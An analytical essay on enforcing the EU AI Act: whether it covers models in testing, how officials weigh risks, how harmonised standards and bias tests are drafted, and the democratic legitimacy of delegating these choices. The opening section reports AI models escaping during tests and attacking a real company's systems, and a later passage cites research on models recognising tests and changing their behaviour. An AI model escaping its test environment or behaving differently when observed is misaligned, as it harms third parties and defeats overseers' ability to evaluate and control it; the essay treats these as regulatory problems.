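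### Does the Act reach models in testing?

The escapes happened during tests, so the companies may be able to rely on the exclusion in Article 2 for work done before a model goes on the market. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the rules as applying to providers that place models on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation" and told Soares that experts have yet to agree on how the Office can use its powers before a model's release.

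The Commission takes a wider view. It repeated to Soares the position in its 2025 guidelines that the duty to assess systemic risks starts with the main training run. Article 55 partly supports this, since it mentions risks from development. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a separate escape in May, which suggests the Commission thinks the reporting duty can cover accidents in testing. The power to evaluate models before release is not settled, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) presents it as if it were.

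The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that escapes by accident and attacks a real company has left the laboratory, but it is not part of such a trial. The Commission would have a better argument that the exclusion does not apply if the company running the test had deliberately connected it to the live internet.

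On the present text, much may depend on whether the company later sells the model in the EU. If it does, the Commission seems to have the stronger case, because it can reasonably ask whether the company assessed the model's risks throughout development, including during the test that went wrong. If the company never releases the model, the Commission would have to apply a law about products to a model that was never a product, so the company's case seems stronger. This is true even if the company sells other models, because the duties in Article 55 attach to particular models.

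A model that breaks into someone's systems does them the same harm whether or not it was for sale. That is a good reason to extend the law to internal testing, but the legislature chose to protect research, and a wider reading would shift some of the burden from the public to researchers. The Court of Justice can interpret the current text, but changing it would require Parliament and the Council.

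Even if the Act applies, some of the Commission's powers would do little. For example, withdrawing a model from the market does not make it safer inside the company's laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. The Commission could also examine whether the two companies kept their commitments under the code.

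### Value judgements in enforcement

The Commission's officials and the panel make value judgements throughout this work, starting with which risks to study. The panel's first topics include the four risks that the code's drafters put on the required list: cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The other topics are evaluations and "socio-technical risks", a broad category grouped with harmful manipulation. The drafters' ranking has therefore largely carried over into enforcement, although Article 68 doesn't require this. Discrimination could come under socio-technical risks, but the panel would have to fit it in alongside the other topics, and most of its experts have other jobs.

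Deciding what merits an alert is a problem of inductive risk. Suppose all 60 members agree that there is a 10% chance that a model can disable a hospital network. If thirty think that is enough for an alert and thirty want more evidence, the alert falls one vote short, although nobody disagrees about the facts. "Reason to suspect" suggests that the legislature wanted a fairly low standard of proof, but "concrete identifiable risk" points towards a higher one, and members who worry about the panel's reputation may prefer to wait.

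Choosing whom to investigate involves more than judging how serious the incident was. Google reported a similar incident in September, but press reports about likely formal proceedings name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may have good reasons for the difference, such as the timing or the quality of the companies' answers. It also has to consider that the public learned of the summer's escapes partly because the companies disclosed them. A heavy fine might make developers more careful about testing, or it might make them less willing to admit what went wrong. Evidence from other industries can help predict which effect is larger, but officials still have to decide how much punishment to give up for candour.

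Judging whether a measure is proportionate is partly a calculation. Suppose that withdrawing a model for a month would cost the businesses that use it €200 million and lower the chance of a serious attack that month from 2% to 1%. In purely financial terms, the withdrawal would be worthwhile if the attack would cause more than €20 billion in damage, because 1% of €20 billion is €200 million. Most attacks would cause less. But if the attack could also kill patients, someone has to decide how to weigh deaths against lost revenue, and neither Article 93 nor Article 101 contains a rule for that.

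### Leaving these choices to officials

Enforcement needs more discretion than law-making. Parliament and the Council cannot vote on each investigation, and letting them do so would be dangerous because politicians might pursue companies they dislike and spare those that employ their voters. Officials also see confidential evidence that a legislature could not debate in public. Companies have the right to respond before the Commission fines them, and the Court can examine its reasoning. If the Commission handles a case badly, Parliament can question the responsible commissioner.

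These controls work better against too much enforcement than against too little. A company that is fined can challenge the decision, but people at risk from a model the AI Office never examined usually have no decision to challenge. If a complaint from a business that builds on someone else's model leads to proceedings, the 2026 implementing regulation lets that business comment before the Commission closes them. The scientific panel has no equivalent right when the AI Office closes an alert. The Commission also has reasons to limit enforcement, because it promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with the US government, which objects to EU rules for American technology companies.

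Officials also need to be able to check what companies tell them. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about compute and test results. More staff would help with that but would not show the public how the AI Office chooses its cases. The Commission could do so without changing the Act, by publishing its enforcement priorities and giving reasons whenever it closes an alert, leaving out business secrets.

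## Technical standards for high-risk AI systems

The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. For high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, the AI Act relies mainly on technical standards to turn broad duties into tests that engineers can run. Articles 9 to 15 require, among other things, acceptable risk, suitable data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The standards associations CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for these requirements.

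### How a standard gains legal effect

The process starts with a request from the Commission. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and an updated one in June 2025. Experts in the associations' joint committee, JTC 21, then write a draft. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who explain the law to the committee but do not draft or vote. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, then collect public comments and vote in a stage called the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows.

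So far only one of the requested standards has completed the process. EN 18286 describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, meaning a company's internal procedures for developing, checking and documenting its AI. The draft failed its first vote, at the enquiry stage, in January 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for the committee, reports that too few national bodies voted in favour and that those bodies represented too little of the population. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC revised the text and adopted it on 12 July.

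CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called the standard "harmonized" that month, but adoption alone has no legal effect. The Commission first had to assess the text and publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, which it did on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies that follow EN 18286 now benefit from the presumption of conformity. The Commission explains in its request that this presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. A company with excellent internal procedures must still show by other means that its system is safe enough.

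### Who sits on the committee

In spring 2025, JTC 21 surveyed its 195 eligible participants about their backgrounds, and 146 replied. The Commission has cited the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which complained to the European Ombudsman about the process, maintains that large technology companies are overrepresented.

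Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the committee does not publish its members' employers. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. The survey is not strong evidence either, because a quarter of the participants did not answer and "independent" could describe a consultant whose clients are AI companies.

Four European organisations represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, and the EU helps pay for their work. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union body ETUC €366,000, for all their work on standards, not only AI. Some of the four organisations hold important positions. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group on risk management. But the national bodies hold the votes, so a trade union that wants to change a draft has to persuade them country by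 country. At a January event organised by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC pointed out that it does not have 34 experts, one for each member country, and said its formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth".

Many high-risk systems will assess job applicants, benefit claimants and migrants, but these people have no direct representation in drafting the standards. Groups such as Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, speak for some of them. Parliament takes no part in the drafting or the vote.

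Efforts to make up for delays have narrowed participation further. Under the measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that passes its enquiry can also skip the formal vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. This is sensible for requests for clearer wording, but an objection that a test tolerates too much discrimination would also have to wait for the next version, and by then companies might already be relying on the first.

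### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Article 9 requires a provider to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgement or how to measure acceptability.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on this duty, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires the provider to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the provider decides which risks are acceptable. The provider lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, adds safeguards, and compares the remaining risk with its own criteria.

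Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use. In tests, the software wrongly sends 8 of every 100,000 urgent calls to the back of the queue. Human call handlers do this 12 times and the best competing product 5 times. A second check by a nurse would reduce the software's errors from 8 to 4 and cost €2 million per 100,000 urgent calls.

| Possible criterion | Is the software acceptable without the nurse? |
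|---|---|
| No more errors than human call handlers | Yes, 8 against 12 |
| No more errors than the best product available | No, 8 against 5 |
| At most 10 errors per 100,000 urgent calls | Yes |
| Add any safeguard that costs less than €1 million per error avoided | No, the nurse costs €500,000 per error avoided |

All of these criteria are objective, in the sense that two inspectors with the same data would reach the same verdict. Careful testing can establish the error rates and the cost of the nurse, but not which criterion to use, and patients and the company have different interests in that choice. The draft requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which would make it hard to ignore a much safer competitor. But it defines that term as what people in the field currently accept as good practice, so a careless industry would have a low standard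 to meet.

Fundamental rights fit this scheme less easily than physical safety does. Engineers are used to asking how many injuries per million uses are tolerable, but if a system rejects even one job applicant because of her religion, that is unlawful discrimination. The draft has an annex on criteria for judging when interferences with fundamental rights are acceptable, but the annex is only "informative", so a company can conform to the standard without following it.

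The Commission may find it awkward to assess a standard that lets every company set its own limit for what is "acceptable". Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and this one would leave a lot. But the standard should also avoid interpreting the law, and setting a single limit would mean interpreting "acceptable" for the whole EU.

### What a bias test has to settle

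Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. JTC 21 is drafting a standard, prEN 18283, on how to measure and treat bias. Its scope already reflects a choice because, according to ETUC, it covers only bias that the provider or the organisation using the system did not intend.

Imagine that a provider tests recruitment software by counting how often it rejects qualified applicants. It rejects 40 of 400 qualified applicants from the majority, or 10%, and 6 of 40 from a minority, or 15%. Before anyone can call this a pass or a fail, a standard has to settle several points:

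- which groups to compare
- which fairness metric to use
- how large a gap to allow
- who gets the benefit of the doubt when the data are inconclusive

With only 40 minority applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 percentage points in the minority's favour to 16 points against it. The system passes if the rule is to fail it only when the data establish a gap, but it fails if the provider has to show that the gap is smaller than 5 points. The first rule also gives companies a reason to test few minority applicants, since a small sample rarely establishes a gap.

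Statisticians can help with much of this. If the provider tested ten times as many people and found the same rates, the interval would shrink to between about 1 and 9 points, and a standard could require a sample of that size. The data would then show that a gap exists, but not whether 5 points is too much, or whether the applicants or the company should bear the remaining doubt. This is the problem of inductive risk again, and the people who write a technical standard have to deal with it unless they leave it to each provider.

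### The constitutional criticism

A few months after the Commission proposed the Act, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. The paper argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in standardisation, where private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would make value-laden choices and Parliament would have no binding veto.

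Since 1985, the EU legislature has set essential requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a small child, and left engineers to work out how large the parts have to be. This method works well when people agree on the aim and can recognise a failure, but they agree less on what counts as fair recruitment. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in her letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

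Defenders of the system reply that standards are voluntary, the Commission checks them and courts can review them. Two Court of Justice judgments help test these replies.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, so the Court can interpret it. One reason was that the Commission requests and monitors such standards. The case came from Ireland, where a builder blamed cracked floors in a Dublin youth centre on the crushed stone beneath them, and the courts had to decide whether the stone met a specification based on a European standard.

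In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because of copyright. The Court overturned the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law.

### How well the replies hold up

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but proving that another method meets the Act can be expensive and uncertain. The Ombudsman noted that a standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards; otherwise they must bring in an outside testing body. In *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court also treated standards as law because of their legal effects, even though companies are generally free to ignore them.

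Moreover, only the provider has this freedom. An applicant whom the software rejects cannot choose a different standard.

The Commission can reject a standard that doesn't serve the Act's purpose, but its checks are limited. It refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, because it is based on a different idea of risk from the Act's. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

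The European Commission has changed its position on its own responsibility for the standards. It first told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for their content or for how the standards associations produce them. After the Ombudsman pointed to the *James Elliott* judgment, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail, but maintained that it cannot interfere with technical content that follows the procedure and complies with the law. This division of roles works for technical questions such as the size of a toy's parts. But if the Act requires only "acceptable" risk, a wide range of limits would comply, and the Commission would have little basis for rejecting any of them.

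Judicial review has the same weakness. After *James Elliott*, the Court can interpret a harmonised standard, and companies or governments can challenge the Commission's decision to publish a reference. A judge could strike down a reference to a standard that ignored discrimination altogether, but would probably leave the institutions wide discretion, as the court did in *Pfizer*, to decide whether a gap of 5 points is too large. A rejected applicant would first need to find out that the software had treated her unfairly, and would then usually have to start in a national court.

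The critics are also largely right about Parliament, although both it and member states can formally object that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard, so an objection is much weaker than Parliament's veto over a delegated act.

Neither judgment gave the public access to the drafting of standards. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Court has not decided whether the public interest might also justify access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

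Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude AI companies, whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to copy the ban, but it doesn't justify keeping the experts' employers secret, because a company can take part openly.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's case page for the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, however, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

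### Delays and the Commission's fallback

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline and then the extended August 2025 one, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research reports that, as of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the Act and the rest were still in development. In July, the Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) listed drafts on risk management, bias, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity among the unfinished work.

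The associations were aiming for the end of 2026, but the risk management standard, still a draft, will almost certainly come later. The Serbian standards body's entry, *naSRPS EN 18228* (ISS, 2026), lists a 12-week ballot that opened on 7 May, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the end of the German comment period. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to the publication of its reference in the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management standard would take effect in August 2027, about four months before the first high-risk rules apply. Companies that design their systems before then will have to work from drafts or set their own criteria.

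Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that depart from the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The last ground suggests that the legislature took the critics' concern seriously. The Commission can act only if the Official Journal contains no reference to a suitable standard and none is likely to appear within a reasonable period. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and a provider that does not follow them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

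The missed deadlines meet one of these conditions. The other is harder to judge, because several drafts are now fairly advanced and the Act does not define a "reasonable period". In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

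For general-purpose models this fallback is not yet available, because it depends on an earlier request for standards and the Commission has made none.

Common specifications would meet part of the constitutional criticism. The Commission would adopt them by implementing act, so national representatives would vote on the text. The Commission, which answers to Parliament, would be responsible for any limit on risk or bias in the text. However, the Commission would still need technical knowledge held largely by the companies, and Parliament could not veto the result.

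## The case for and against deciding values below the legislature

Defenders of delegation seldom claim that the decisions made below Parliament and the Council are free of value judgements. Their case is that others may legitimately make such judgements if four things are true:

1. Technology changes faster than legislation.
2. Specialised bodies know more than legislators.
3. The legislature has already fixed the aims.
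4. The legislature can take any decision back.

Legislators have reason to delegate decisions to bodies that can act faster and know more than they do. The result is supposed to stay democratic because elected legislators set the aims and can reverse the decisions. Without these safeguards, delegation can be fast and well informed but still undemocratic.

### Majone, Tucker and Scharpf

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the best-known European defence of delegation. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, Majone (1996) argued that democracies need "non-majoritarian institutions", his term for bodies, such as central banks and regulatory agencies, that exercise public powers without answering directly to voters or their representatives. The usual reason is that politicians who face an election soon cannot credibly promise to stick to a policy whose benefits come later.

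Majone attached conditions to this defence. He thought such bodies raised only minor problems of legitimacy while their tasks were narrow and their independence limited, and he expected doubts to grow in direct proportion to their role. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014), he believed the EU had outgrown the defence. In 2005 he had still considered the European Central Bank's legitimacy problems manageable, because anyone could check the inflation figures against its main goal of stable prices. The Commission, by contrast, had so many functions that its overall performance was hard to judge. The euro crisis then made him fear a "democratic default", a total failure of democracy at the European level.

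Paul Tucker, a former central banker, sets a stricter test in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). Expertise cannot justify handing over a decision, he argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, because experts can publish advice and let politicians decide. What can justify it is the need for a credible commitment. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions, which in short are:

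- The legislature can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost.
- Politicians would have trouble committing to the policy themselves.
- The tools are likely to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
- The agency will not make big choices about distribution, society's values or political power.
- The legislature is able to oversee the agency and the policy.
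- Officials can earn enough public esteem to make them want to reach the goal.

Tucker wrote these conditions for agencies that neither the government nor parliament controls from day to day. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it is not such an agency. The conditions are still useful for judging the experts who drafted the code of practice and the companies that set their own risk limits, because voters have even less control over both groups.

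Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from participation and a government that responds to what people want, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve common problems. He argues that success in one cannot fully make up for failure in the other. He also holds that the more a policy interferes with people's lives, liberty, property or deep convictions, the stronger its justification must be.

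Scharpf criticises Majone's defence for assuming that regulation mostly makes everyone better off, when in practice it also leaves some people worse off. For example, opening monopoly services to competition may have helped consumers, but it also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs.

### Is legislation too slow?

The record under the AI Act gives only partial support to the argument from speed.

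| Decision | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Signature, June 2024 | Almost 38 months |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | Signature, 8 July 2026 | Under 8 months |
| General-purpose code of practice | Call for participants, 30 July 2024 | Publication, 10 July 2025 | Just over 11 months |
| First harmonised standard | Commission request, May 2023 | Reference in the Official Journal, October 2026 | About 41 months |
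| New compute threshold | Commission receives the power, August 2024 | None by early December 2026 | 28 months so far |

The Omnibus went through the legislature's usual steps. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), two committees led the work and three others gave opinions. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March, the Council committed on 13 May to accepting the agreed text, and Parliament approved it on 16 June.

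The comparison makes the legislature look somewhat better than it should. The original start date for the high-risk rules, 2 August 2026, put everyone under pressure, and postponing a duty is easier than writing one. Parliament and the Council could hardly pass a law every time a developer released a stronger model.

Still, the Omnibus took 231 days from proposal to signature, while a delegated act must wait up to six months after the Commission has drafted and adopted it. The Commission's delay over the threshold has little to do with procedure, because it has not yet adopted anything for Parliament and the Council to examine. Speed is therefore a good argument for delegating frequent updates to numbers and test methods, but a much weaker one for delegating a choice that may stand for years, such as which systemic risks every provider must assess.

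### Knowing the facts and choosing the trade-off

The AI Office and the scientific panel know more about AI models than most members of Parliament do. They can estimate how often a test misses a dangerous model or the effects of a month's delay. This knowledge does not give them authority to decide how many missed models to accept to avoid the delay. Under Tucker's solution, the panel would publish several possible limits with their likely consequences, and politicians would choose one.

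Experts' advantage is also smaller than it looks for some harms. Orwat and colleagues point out that chemical regulators can measure the exposure at which workers start to fall ill. Researchers can find out what causes software to discriminate, but they cannot find a level of exposure below which discrimination is harmless.

A defender of delegation can answer that explaining the options and choosing between them are hard to separate. A politician choosing between a limit of 60% and 70% on a test of laboratory skills will depend on experts to explain what either number means, and the explanation may steer the choice. This is a real difficulty, but it justifies having several experts explain, including some who disagree, rather than letting one group choose.

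Delegation is better justified here as a way to make commitments to safety rules credible than as a way to use expert knowledge. Governments may be tempted to relax those rules when a national company complains, and France and Germany pressed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. A body that does not need to please those companies could resist that pressure.

According to Franchino (2002), Majone recognised two reasons for delegating to the Commission, efficiency and credibility. Franchino examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found, to his surprise, that legal constraints on the Commission's powers were generally more common where the reason was credibility. So legislators who delegate to make a commitment credible do not necessarily leave the body they choose unconstrained.

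However, the AI Act delegates decisions without insulating the decision-makers much from political and commercial pressure. The Commission supervises AI companies, promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with the US government, so it faces several of the temptations that delegation is supposed to remove. Companies that set their own limits face the strongest temptation. By Tucker's reasoning, legislators have given up some political control and gained little credible commitment in return.

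### Has the legislature fixed the aims?

Some parts of the Act leave the Commission little to decide about values. Under Article 53, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Commission may adopt delegated acts on how providers measure and calculate certain figures in their technical documentation. The stated purpose is to make the documentation comparable and verifiable, and two officials who disagree about politics could still agree on whether a method achieves that. Article 47 lets the Commission update the contents of the form in which providers declare that a high-risk system complies, which also involves few decisions about values.

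The definition of systemic risk, by contrast, lists the interests to protect but does not rank them or set a tolerable level of harm. Tucker recommends that an agency with several goals have them strictly ranked, so that it pursues the second only once it has met the first. Article 1 of the Act does not rank its aims, so an official who favours safety and one who favours innovation can both claim to be carrying out the legislature's wishes.

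A body with such loose aims can end up making important law. Money and Banking gives an American example from Tucker's book. Congress made financial fraud a crime in 1934, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, began treating insider trading as an offence only decades later. Although many people would agree with the result, Congress had not chosen it.

Loose aims matter more when the public can't judge a regulator by its results. The public can judge a central bank by inflation, but it can hardly judge an AI regulator by whether rare disasters occur. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, while a lax one allows 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% under the strict regulator and about 95% under the lax one, so voters would learn almost nothing from five quiet years about which one they had. In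 Scharpf's terms, output legitimacy is hard to earn here, so the choice of limit needs more input legitimacy than an ordinary technical rule does.

### Can the legislature take a decision back?

Scharpf accepts independent agencies in national democracies partly because parliaments can reverse their choices, or end their independence, by ordinary legislation. Under the AI Act, the power to block or reverse a decision depends on the decision's legal form.

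| Decision | Parliament | Council | Member states | EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act itself | Can amend it with the Council, on a Commission proposal | Can amend it with Parliament, on a Commission proposal | Vote through the Council | Can annul parts that breach the treaties |
| Delegated act | Can block it within three to six months or revoke the power later, but not amend the text | Same as Parliament | National experts advise without a vote | Can annul it, for example for changing an essential element |
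| Implementing act | Can object that it exceeds the Commission's powers, without binding effect | Same as Parliament | Can block a draft through the committee, subject to appeal | Can annul it |
| Guidelines | No veto | No veto | Advise through the AI Board and can ask for an update | Can interpret the Act differently; can annul guidelines that bind in practice |
| Harmonised standard | Can object; the Commission decides | No formal role | National standards bodies vote on the text; governments can object, and the Commission decides | Can interpret it and annul the decision to publish its reference |
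| Code of practice | No veto | No veto | Give an opinion through the AI Board | Can reject its reading of the Act in a dispute |
| Commission decision on one company | No veto | No veto | The AI Board must be consulted before an evaluation | Can annul it and change a fine |
| A company's safety framework | None | None | None | Can examine it only if a dispute reaches them |

In principle, Parliament and the Council can override the decisions in every row below the first by passing a new law, but only the Commission can propose one. Parliament can ask for a proposal, and the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. The legislature therefore needs the Commission's cooperation even to reverse the Commission's own decisions.

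Disagreement between Parliament and the Council makes reversal harder still. Suppose most of Parliament wants a compute threshold of 3 × 10^25, the Council wants 10^26, and each judges other numbers by how many times larger or smaller they are than its own. If the Commission adopts 6 × 10^25, neither will object, because both find it closer to their preferred number than the present 10^25. They will not agree on a replacement afterwards either, since Parliament would vote only for a lower number and the Council only for a higher one. The Commission could therefore set any number from 3 × 10^25 to just under 9 × 10^25 without being blocked or reversed, even though both institutions keep all their formal powers.

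The legislature cannot undo the effects of some decisions made below it. Under Article 93, a provider in talks with the AI Office can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Officials and one company may therefore settle by negotiation how much risk is tolerable for a particular model. Parliament could change the law for later cases, but the commitments would already have shaped how the company released its model.

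The courts are a limited substitute. As Orwat and colleagues note, somebody has to bring a case, the answer may take years, and a judgment about one situation does not always apply to another. Even when a court rejects an unlawful limit, it may be unable to choose the right one.

### Control weakens as the choices become concrete

These gaps make a stronger criticism together than separately. Legislators choose the general wording, but they have less control as others turn it into specific requirements for companies. In the Act, elected politicians required providers to "mitigate" systemic risks. In the code, unelected experts turned this into a duty to keep risks acceptable. Each company then chooses the test score at which its extra safeguards begin, and Parliament has no say in that choice. The score affects people far more directly than the word "mitigate" does.

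Orwat and colleagues come closest to stating this criticism in full, objecting in their analysis of the Commission's 2021 proposal that value judgements are scattered among the Commission, national authorities, standards bodies and companies. Carey makes a similar complaint about the definition of systemic risk, Martin Ebers about the code, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius about standards.

Orwat and colleagues also argue that a company weighs other people's rights against its own profit, whereas a court or legislature that limits a fundamental right has to show that the limit serves a public interest. They add that companies accept different levels of risk, so people who are supposed to have the same rights get different levels of protection depending on whose system they encounter.

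Legislators do not always have less control over more concrete decisions. The compute threshold is very concrete, yet Parliament can veto changes to it, and legislators themselves wrote the detailed ban on AI-generated intimate images. Their control depends more on a decision's legal form than on how concrete it is. But for systemic risk, the most concrete choices happen to take the legal forms that give legislators the least control, so the criticism holds there.

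### Would legislators do any better?

The best reply is that moving these choices up to the legislature would not make them more democratic, because legislators lack workable criteria and do their own bargaining in private. Majone and Scharpf both support parts of this reply, though neither was writing about AI. Scharpf doubts that election campaigns encourage an honest search for the common interest. Majone argues that politicians who want to be re-elected often care little about a policy's results. He also thinks voters use European elections mostly to judge their national governments, which would make those elections a poor source of authority for choices about AI.

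The Act's history supports the case for deciding values below the legislature. Negotiators settled the definition of systemic risk in secret, whereas the code's drafters published three drafts for comment. People who cared about discrimination could at least see that it had been removed from the list of risks that must be assessed, and protest. They could not do so while the Act's definition was being negotiated. Legislators also had no scale of AI risk on which to set a limit.

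This is a serious reply, but it proves less than it seems to, because people who can comment on published drafts still can't remove whoever makes the decision, as they could in an election. Tucker writes, "But we cannot vote out our unelected governors." The trilogue was secret, but it ended in a public vote by people who can lose their seats.

Legislators can also write precise criteria when they want to, as they did for intimate images. They could have ranked the protected interests or named an ability that no released model may have, without needing a formula for risk. Majone himself observes that voters *can* hold politicians responsible when politicians have to take public positions on specific programmes. A single vote on a finished package of more than a hundred articles does not force them to take such positions. His point therefore supports putting the main value judgements to a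 separate vote more than it supports keeping them away from politicians.

### Remedies and their costs

The mildest remedy is to make the bodies that now decide publish their reasons. Majone (1998) recommends making regulators more accountable rather than less independent. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" to Scharpf's two sources of legitimacy, input and output. She means the quality of the process between them, including its openness and accountability. Tucker wants agencies to publish the principles that will guide their discretion and data that lets outsiders check their forecasts.

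For the AI Office, this could mean stating how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed danger, or explaining why it closed a qualified alert. The Commission could do this without a new law. One opportunity is the report it must make on most of its delegated powers by the end of October 2028.

Publishing reasons takes staff time, and a company that knows exactly what triggers an investigation may stay just below the threshold. Officials may also write reasons that justify a choice they made on other grounds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works well when a company is hiding how a simple system operates, but helps less when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, because the published results may then be misleading. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's, and offers the conclusions as hypotheses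 because one person made all the ratings. Most importantly, Parliament could criticise the published reasons but would have no power to change the decision.

A parliamentary vote on codes of practice would go further. It would address Ebers's complaint that Parliament had too little influence on the 2025 code, and it would make legislators take a public position on questions such as whether discrimination belongs among the risks that providers must assess. Parliament and the Council would first have to amend the Act, and in 2026 they went in the opposite direction by removing the committee vote on giving a code general validity.

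A vote in Parliament would add months to each revision and give lobbyists a second chance to weaken the text. It would also be odd to hold one on a voluntary document, because a company could refuse to sign what Parliament had just approved. Parliament could avoid some of the delay by voting only on the list of required risks and leaving the methods to experts, but the list would not bind everyone unless it became part of the law.

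Legislators could answer the criticism most directly by setting tolerance levels in the law itself. Orwat and colleagues want society to identify value judgements openly and settle them through democratic procedures, and they argue that substantive legal standards would also give companies more certainty about their investments. Tucker similarly suggests that, for banking, a legislature could set how often it is prepared to see a severe financial crisis. For AI, a limit on what a released model may be able to do would be easier to check than a limit on the probability of disaster.

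The legislature could easily get such a level wrong. If it is too strict, the EU loses useful models, and if it is too lax, companies can cite the law as a reason to do nothing more. Orwat and colleagues themselves expect that society will have to revisit these balances regularly as the technology develops, which takes up parliamentary time and reopens old disputes. They also warn that numbers can create a false impression of objectivity. Few politicians would want to defend a published tolerance for deaths, even a very low one, in an election.

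A last possibility is to separate the supervision of AI models from the Commission's other work. Tucker's design rules call for a committee whose members each have one vote and serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician appoints them all. Such a body would be better able to resist companies and governments, and its record would be easier to judge than the Commission's.

The EU would have to keep the new agency's powers within the limits the Court accepted for the financial markets authority, and Parliament would no longer have a commissioner who answers to it for individual decisions. Tucker's own conditions also rule out giving an insulated agency big choices about society's values, so Parliament and the Council would have to decide how much risk is acceptable before they created it.
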